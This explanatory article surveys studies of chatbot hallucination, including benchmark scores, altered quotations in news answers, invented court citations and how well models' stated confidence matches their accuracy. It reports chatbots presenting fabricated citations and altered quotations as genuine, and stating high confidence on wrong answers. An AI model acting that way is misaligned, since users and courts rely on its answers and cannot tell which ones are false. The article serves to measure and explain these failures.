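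Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than 46, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Voss (2026) gave Carbon a similar rate in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* and described it as how often the model hallucinates. Carbon's rate is 11% on Artificial Analysis' own page, and neither model's rate is a share of all its answers.

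AA-Omniscience now also counts towards a general ranking, the Intelligence Index, as Kalai and colleagues recommended for penalties of this kind. The index combines nine tests, and AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and "1 − hallucination rate" a weight of 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If this formula were applied to the two small OpenAI models' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-thinking-mini would get about 5.5 of the 15 available points and o4-mini about 2.5.

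The formula therefore rewards caution, perhaps too generously. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn 5 points, twice as many as o4-mini, even if it knew nothing. But it would earn nothing for accuracy and do badly on the other eight tests, so developers have little reason to build such a model.

### Size, reasoning and the decision to abstain

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, accuracy clearly rises with the number of parameters. Hallucination rates don't fall in the same way, and some small models had higher net scores than much larger ones. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

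Kalai and colleagues give a reason a small model might find it easier to abstain. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, is an extreme case. It had a hallucination rate of 1% in earlier standings from Artificial Analysis. A model that small can't know many of these facts, so it must have declined nearly every question.

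General ability doesn't predict this kind of reliability either. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B did well on the Intelligence Index of the time but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because it guessed so often. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was the best of the eight models on palindromes in SyntaxBench, but a procedure for comparing letters doesn't help a model recall a date or detect that it can't recall one.

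There is less evidence on reasoning modes. OpenAI claims in its post that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. But o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini both reason before they answer, and o4-mini declined 1% of the SimpleQA questions while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't make a model cautious, and the difference more likely comes from how OpenAI trained the two models. More reasoning also doesn't seem to add much knowledge at high effort settings, since Fable 5.1 scored 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. Extra steps can help a model narrow down a fact it partly remembers, but not derive one it never learned.

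The leading model also varied by subject, which a single net score does not show. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

### Hard questions and imperfect grading

Artificial Analysis picks questions that are difficult for leading models. A model that answers 22% of them wrongly will be wrong much less often on everyday questions, and web search would help with many of the remaining errors. The results are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how likely a chatbot's next answer is to be false. They also cover only short answers in English, so they can't show how often a model invents a source in a longer reply.

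The way Artificial Analysis makes the questions could favour some models. Jackson and colleagues note that GPT-5's wording may suit models from the same family. The difficulty filter could instead put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage, because it is more likely to keep questions they got wrong.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Argon's wrong answers make up about 2 to 4% of all questions. If AA-Omniscience had the same share of faulty questions as SimpleQA, roughly 3%, a large part of Argon's errors could be correct answers marked wrong. Jackson and colleagues don't estimate how many errors their key contains.

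Automated grading adds its own errors. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did, but its instructions contain contradictions. The grader must accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is 100 million, but mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28. It must also accept 1.75 metres as the height of someone who is 1.73 metres tall, despite a rule that numbers must match to the last significant figure. Such cases may be rare, and the same grader scores every model, so the rankings should be less affected than the scores.

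Small gaps between models mean little. The choice of 3,000 questions alone gives Fable 5.1's net score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its two-point gap behind Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. Leaked questions seem less of a concern. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, scores on those questions should be noticeably higher.

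None of these tests shows whether a model that declined a question knew the answer. In one of the grader's examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the response gets the same "not attempted" grade as a blank.

Accuracy therefore measures a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions. If it had guessed on those and got a quarter right, it would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68%. Declining would still have been the better choice, because under the test's scoring a guess with a 25% chance of being right loses half a point on average. But if Carbon would have been right on most of them, it was withholding useful answers. Researchers could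 check by rerunning the test with abstention forbidden and counting how many of the declined questions Carbon gets right.

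## Quotations, citations and answers from deployed chatbots

A grader can accept several wordings of a short factual answer, but a quotation is correct only if every word matches the original and the speaker or source is right. A chatbot that has the gist of what someone said can put quotation marks around a fluent paraphrase, and a reader can't tell it from the original by looking at it.

Exact wording is difficult for a language model because it writes by picking likely tokens, and a synonym is often nearly as likely as the original word. Longer quotations are also more likely to contain an error. If a model recalls each word correctly with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of getting a 25-word quotation entirely right, and about a 13% chance for 100 words.

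A chatbot can misquote a source even when it has access to the original. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, gives an example. The BBC asked Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity quoted the head of their union, Sharon Graham, as describing "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Her actual words, in the BBC article that Perplexity linked to, were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation".

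### Four ways to fail

A quotation or citation can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different check:

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a court case that doesn't exist | Look up the source |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | ChatGPT links a statement about Pope Francis to the Wikipedia page of a Finnish broadcaster | Read the source |
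| Altered wording | "Savage pay cuts" becomes "drastic pay reductions" | Compare the quotation with the original, word for word |
| Wrong attribution | ChatGPT credits Volodymyr Zelensky with his economy minister's words | Find out who said the words |

An answer can pass one check and fail another. The minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT's answer was wrong even though a search for that phrase would find it and the article ChatGPT cited named the right speaker.

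An invented quotation can come with a real source. In one answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but the phrase was not in the linked article. This error belongs with the unsupported claims because the article exists.

Altered wording ranges from harmless to seriously misleading. Perplexity quoted a statement that Turkey had not met the criteria for EU membership, but the European Parliament had said that the criteria were not up for negotiation. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The Canadian journalist who checked the answer thought ChatGPT had probably turned the outlets' summary into a quotation.

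### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often a cited source exists and how often it supports the claim. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model reads the conversation and asks follow-up questions until there have been three turns. Every question tells the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

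Another program then picks up to five claims from each answer and searches for the cited sources. It can read full documents, including PDFs, whereas older automated checkers often read only the short extracts in search results. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so for those the program looks for packages and functions that don't exist.

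To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field. The table shows the results on research questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

| Model | Source wrong | Content unsupported | Either failure | Source right, content unsupported |
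|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search reduced Opus 4.5's source errors by 82% and its content errors by 65%. It also removed most of GPT-5.2's wrong sources, but barely changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. Checking only that each source exists would miss about 76% of Opus 4.5's remaining failures and 88% of GPT-5.2's.

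This may be partly because many research papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model can cite a paper after reading only its title and summary. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often. That could explain some of the gap between them, since encyclopedia pages are easier to open and read.

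Search did not reduce hallucinations in every field. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. Opus 4.5's average rate over the four fields fell from 60.0% to 30.2% with search, but its rate on coding rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

A claim counts toward these rates if its cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For example, ChatGPT's statement that Francis was the first pope from Latin America is true, but HalluHard would count it as a hallucination because the linked page was about a broadcaster. The questions are also deliberately hard, and models without search had to cite sources from memory, so an ordinary conversation should produce fewer failures.

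The automated judge adds some uncertainty. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on just over 120 claims from the research questions. The judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of verdicts about sources but only 87.9% of verdicts about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so even people who have read a paper sometimes differ on whether it supports a claim.

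In the fields with citations, hallucination rates were higher in later answers than in earlier ones, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. Once a false reference is in the conversation, it's part of the text that the model continues from. In coding, hallucination rates fell as the conversation went on, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

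In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. A little familiarity seems to be enough to prompt an answer, as with Claude's guess about Andrej Karpathy's paper. A model that refuses to discuss a made-up paper may therefore still misdescribe an obscure real one.

The newest models in HalluHard, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. Later models seem to invent fewer sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Researchers tried the original prompts for 50 widely cited language model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

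That analysis appeared in a blog post that wasn't peer reviewed, and it concerns invented references, which were already the smaller problem in HalluHard. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that invented references in scientific papers have nonetheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

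A chatbot can also fail at attribution when the user supplies the exact words. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this with eight AI search tools, and Columbia Journalism Review published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total.

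The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and xAI's Grok 3 on 94%.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. It expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its 134 wrong answers, or 89%, were confident errors. Of the eight chatbots, only Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

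The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Subscribers may not notice the additional errors. OpenAI's two small models showed the same trade-off on SimpleQA.

The chatbots' links were also unreliable. In 154 of its 200 answers, Grok 3 cited a link that led to an error page, sometimes even when it had named the right article. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source 115 times. A working link to the wrong article is harder to spot than a dead link, which a user notices on clicking it.

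Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the tools could not have found every article there. But a tool can still say that it couldn't open an article, and the researchers expected that response. They asked each question only once and note that repeating it would probably give different answers. The tested versions are also old now, so the figures are best read as a record of past performance.

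### Altered quotations in the news

In the study that found Perplexity had rewritten Graham's words, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", came from real audiences. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its reporting where possible, and its journalists checked the answers against the sources. In total, the journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

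The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. They affected 31% of the answers and included missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim. The journalists also found significant errors of fact or quotation in 20% of the answers, and some answers had both kinds of problem.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Gemini had the highest error rate, at 20% of 290 answers, and Copilot had the lowest, at 4% of 190. Copilot also quoted least often. About 1% of all its answers contained a significant quotation error, compared with about 9% of Gemini's. A chatbot can therefore avoid many false quotations by paraphrasing openly, although a paraphrase can still misrepresent its source.

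The chatbots refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added. This refusal rate of about 0.5% was down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU links the low rate to overconfidence, because the chatbots filled gaps with explanation where a journalist would have written that the facts weren't known. For instance, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

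Public broadcasters have an interest in these results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting and the study argues for that. However, their journalists were well placed to judge whether an answer matched their own articles, and the published examples show the original wording beside the altered version. The study also reports that in the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods.

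The chatbots in the study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations out of date. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a more recent assessment, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Its researchers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency and civic responsibility.

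The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated rules or figures as current, and others described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The chatbots also differed in how clearly they attributed claims to sources, and one abandoned a coherent answer it had given before.

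Repeating the questions addresses a weakness of the Tow Center test, which recorded one answer per excerpt. If a chatbot answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the result of a single test depends on the day. Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot. These answers still cover only 22 questions, so they are good evidence of how consistently a chatbot answers those questions but weak evidence of how often it is wrong in general. Full Fact also assessed whole answers rather than the wording of quotations.

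### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best-known public record of invented sources, because a judge or opposing lawyer can look up every case a brief cites. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that appeals courts have since quoted to other lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

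Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It had about 712 decisions from around the world by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

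LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, classed 53% of 3,609 errors in US cases as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. A filing can contain more than one kind of error. Charlotin lists one invented case and one false quotation in *Campbell v. Campbell*, a Texas appeal from January 2026, for which the court gave a warning.

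The true share of false quotations is probably higher than 20%, because finding one requires opening the real opinion and searching for the words, while looking up a citation is enough to expose an invented case. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These less visible errors may make up more of the total as chatbots invent fewer cases.

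Judges have made the same mistakes. In Mississippi, a law clerk used an AI tool to draft an order in a dispute over how public schools teach diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, quoted invented passages of the state law at issue and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the court's injunction and sent the case to a different judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). False quotations are especially harmful in such a case because the court has to interpret the law's actual words.

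### Counts without an error rate

A count of cases doesn't show how often legal work done with AI contains invented material. That would require

Error rate = filings made with AI that contain such errors ÷ all filings made with AI

The database includes only some of the cases, and nobody knows how many filings were made with AI. Robert reports 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. The rate would be 3.8% if those came from 10,000 filings made with AI, but 0.04% if they came from a million. Charlotin thinks that there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but we can't tell from the count alone.

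The count of cases is also incomplete. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It omits mere allegations, and errors that nobody noticed can't appear. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* includes suspected as well as confirmed cases in the United Kingdom, so its total of 100 isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's figures.

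The number of cases fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That's plausible, especially since lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising and cases are falling, the rate of detected errors should be falling too.

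Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years, but the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Unless the counting rules changed, Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases later, roughly a quarter of the 944. The drop from the first quarter to the third is only 19%, so late additions could shrink it considerably. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may write about the problem less often now that it's familiar.

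Court decisions reveal little about how confident a chatbot's answer was, because they describe what someone filed but usually not the conversation that produced it. The chatbot may have warned that a case it cited needed checking, and the user may have ignored or deleted the warning.

In a controlled test, researchers choose the questions and check every answer, so they can calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Magesh and others, which found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even with access to a database of documents. Those rates describe answers before a lawyer has checked them, so they can't be converted into a share of court filings. The tools have also changed since the test.

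## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

If a chatbot put a low percentage beside its doubtful citations and letter counts, users would know which answers to check. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower percentages than right ones. A model can do this well even if its percentages don't match how often it is right, and the reverse is also possible.

### Calibration and discrimination

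A model that is right 70% of the time and writes "70% sure" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, just as the "55%" didn't in the earlier palindrome example. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The AUROC is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.5, the same as if it assigned confidence at random. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

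*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model with the opposite problem. The model gave its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%:

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
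| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model was badly overconfident in every confidence band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. Its estimates still helped pick out the easier conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 6 of the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or higher, but only 3 of the other 61.

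If the model had written "10%" beside every conjecture, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.09, but its estimates would not have helped anyone choose which conjecture to start with. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1.

Overconfidence is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a model's "80% sure" answers are consistently right 40% of the time, a program can replace the 80 with a 40. This requires a record of similar questions with known answers. The adjustment can't help a model that gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

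### Answer probabilities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, if the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

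Post-training can make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) compares the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the calibration error, grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for assigning realistic probabilities to the possible next tokens, while post-training rewards it for producing the answer that scores best.

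An assistant's probabilities can still help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that on MMLU questions, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had an AUROC of 0.751 and a calibration error of 0.104. Google's PaLM 2 had an AUROC of 0.746 and a calibration error of 0.154. Both AUROCs are well above the chance level of 0.5, but if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about a quarter of the time.

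Many commercial services don't release answer probabilities, and these are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Once a model has written "so every pair matches", it may give "yes" a probability near 1 even if it made a mistake several steps earlier.

### Stated percentages on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. To calculate calibration error, the paper groups answers by stated confidence, squares the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in the usual version, which doesn't square them.

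In the first results, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%, so its average stated confidence must have been above 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest calibration error of the eight models, at 73%, and answered 8.5% of the questions correctly.

These errors are larger than they would be on ordinary questions because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models had failed, which lowered accuracy but not confidence. This selection may also have favoured questions with a tempting wrong answer. A well-calibrated model should still have stated lower confidence on such hard questions, so the results show overconfidence, but they don't measure how overconfident the same models are in everyday use.

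Kalai and colleagues also object to treating the exam's calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that gave only false answers, each at 0% confidence, would have a calibration error of zero, while one that gave only true answers at 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from faults in the exam itself. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, then scored newer models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

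| Model | Right, original | Calibration error, original | Right, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40% | 46.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45% | 43.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55% | 38.8% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56% | 36.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56% | 48.2% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66% | 38.2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73% | 29.0% | 63% |

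The corrections lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% as its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Many of its confident answers had counted as errors only because the answer key was wrong. Even after the corrections, all seven models were far from calibrated.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model in the table but had one of the larger calibration errors. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results from May 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview again had the highest accuracy, at 46%. Its calibration error was 51%, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

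### Easier questions and exact answers

Models look much better calibrated on easier questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four choices each and asked for a probability with every answer. There are 50 questions of each of four types:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
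- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, at 0.367. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%.

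Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, despite its calibration error of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests use different measures, but the difficulty of the questions probably explains more of the gap. High confidence does little harm to a model's score when most of its answers are right. Gemini answered 82.7% of the ConfidenceBench questions correctly, so it could have scored about 0.143 by stating 83% confidence in every answer.

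The same calculation helps compare the models with a person. A volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a Brier score of 0.105. At that accuracy, giving the same confidence every time would score 0.208 at best. The volunteer was therefore much better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Gemini made up for this by getting more answers right. But one volunteer can't represent people in general.

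ConfidenceBench has no palindromes or letter counts, but it does include calculations, which are also formal checks. Nearly all the models got most of the calculations right, and their confidence was well calibrated. However, a model that gets almost everything right can be calibrated by always claiming to be almost certain, so this result is weak evidence that models notice their own mistakes. Testing that would require formal checks that the model often fails, such as long palindromes and strings that are almost palindromes.

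Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the questions about exact words, which are closer to quotation. Several OpenAI and Google models often refused to answer these questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and the test scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. The scores therefore partly reflect the companies' copyright policies.

On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, which is what someone with no information should say. But they were right more than 25% of the time, so they scored as underconfident. Some of the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

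### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

A model can also be overconfident when it is usually right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked recent models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions that required them to use evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only about 82% of them were right. A user relying on the confidence score would have almost no way to tell which answers were in the wrong 18%.

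Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. In the same band, it was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. It did worse in the 80–89 band, where its confidence averaged 86 and 65% of its answers were right, but that band contained only 20 answers.

Reasoning seems to improve calibration a little. In the first results from Humanity's Last Exam, the four reasoning models had calibration errors of 73% to 83%, compared with 84% to 89% for the other four. But the comparison was between different models, and two of the reasoning models answered only the questions without images.

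ConfidenceBench offers a fairer comparison because it ran the same GPT-5 model at three reasoning settings. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so more reasoning helped up to the standard setting but not beyond it.

Even the first improvement may not come from better calibration, because the Brier score also falls when a model gets more answers right. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, which tested models on unanswerable questions and found that training them to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

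### Hedging words

Most people don't ask for a percentage, so the only sign of doubt they get is a phrase such as "I think" or "possibly". Researchers can have a second model score how assertive each answer is, then compute an AUROC as before.

Readers can't use hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones if the model rarely hedges. In the Tow Center's 2025 attribution test, ChatGPT hedged so seldom that even if every hedge fell on a wrong answer, its unhedged answers were right at most 36% of the time. A current model might do better, but when a model hedges this rarely, its confident tone is almost no evidence of accuracy. Making the model sound more cautious would not help by itself, because the extra hedges could fall on right answers as often as on wrong ones.

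### Agreement and semantic entropy

Measuring agreement across repeated answers by simply comparing the texts doesn't work well, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers that mean the same before measuring how much they vary:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the model's usual randomness on.
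2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Compute the share of answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares.

If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

Semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same, and it grows as they spread over more groups. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these answers:

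| Group | Answers | Share | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "Sydney, New South Wales" (1) | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two answers mean the same thing. Without grouping the answers by meaning, the six different wordings would give an entropy of 1.70. A model that gave the right answer every time, in six wordings with the same counts, would also score 1.70 without grouping but zero with it.

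*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

Semantic entropy detects errors that change from one answer to the next, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but it misses errors that a model repeats. If a model wrongly answers "yes" all ten times when asked whether the camel version of the Panama sentence is a palindrome, its semantic entropy is zero, which indicates complete confidence. This matters for formal checks because the small models described earlier strongly tend to repeat the same answer, such as "no" for palindromes or "1" for letter counts.

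Answers to yes-or-no checks can fall into only two groups, so semantic entropy gives the same ranking as counting how many of the ten answers agree. Its advantage is in open questions, where a right answer can be worded in many ways.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state confidence percentages that better match its accuracy. Training on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. If the reward instead uses a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the model gets the best average result by stating its true chance of being right.

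The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, though. A model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence, just like the first model in Kalai and colleagues' objection. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual reward for a right answer:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

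p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores about 0.24.

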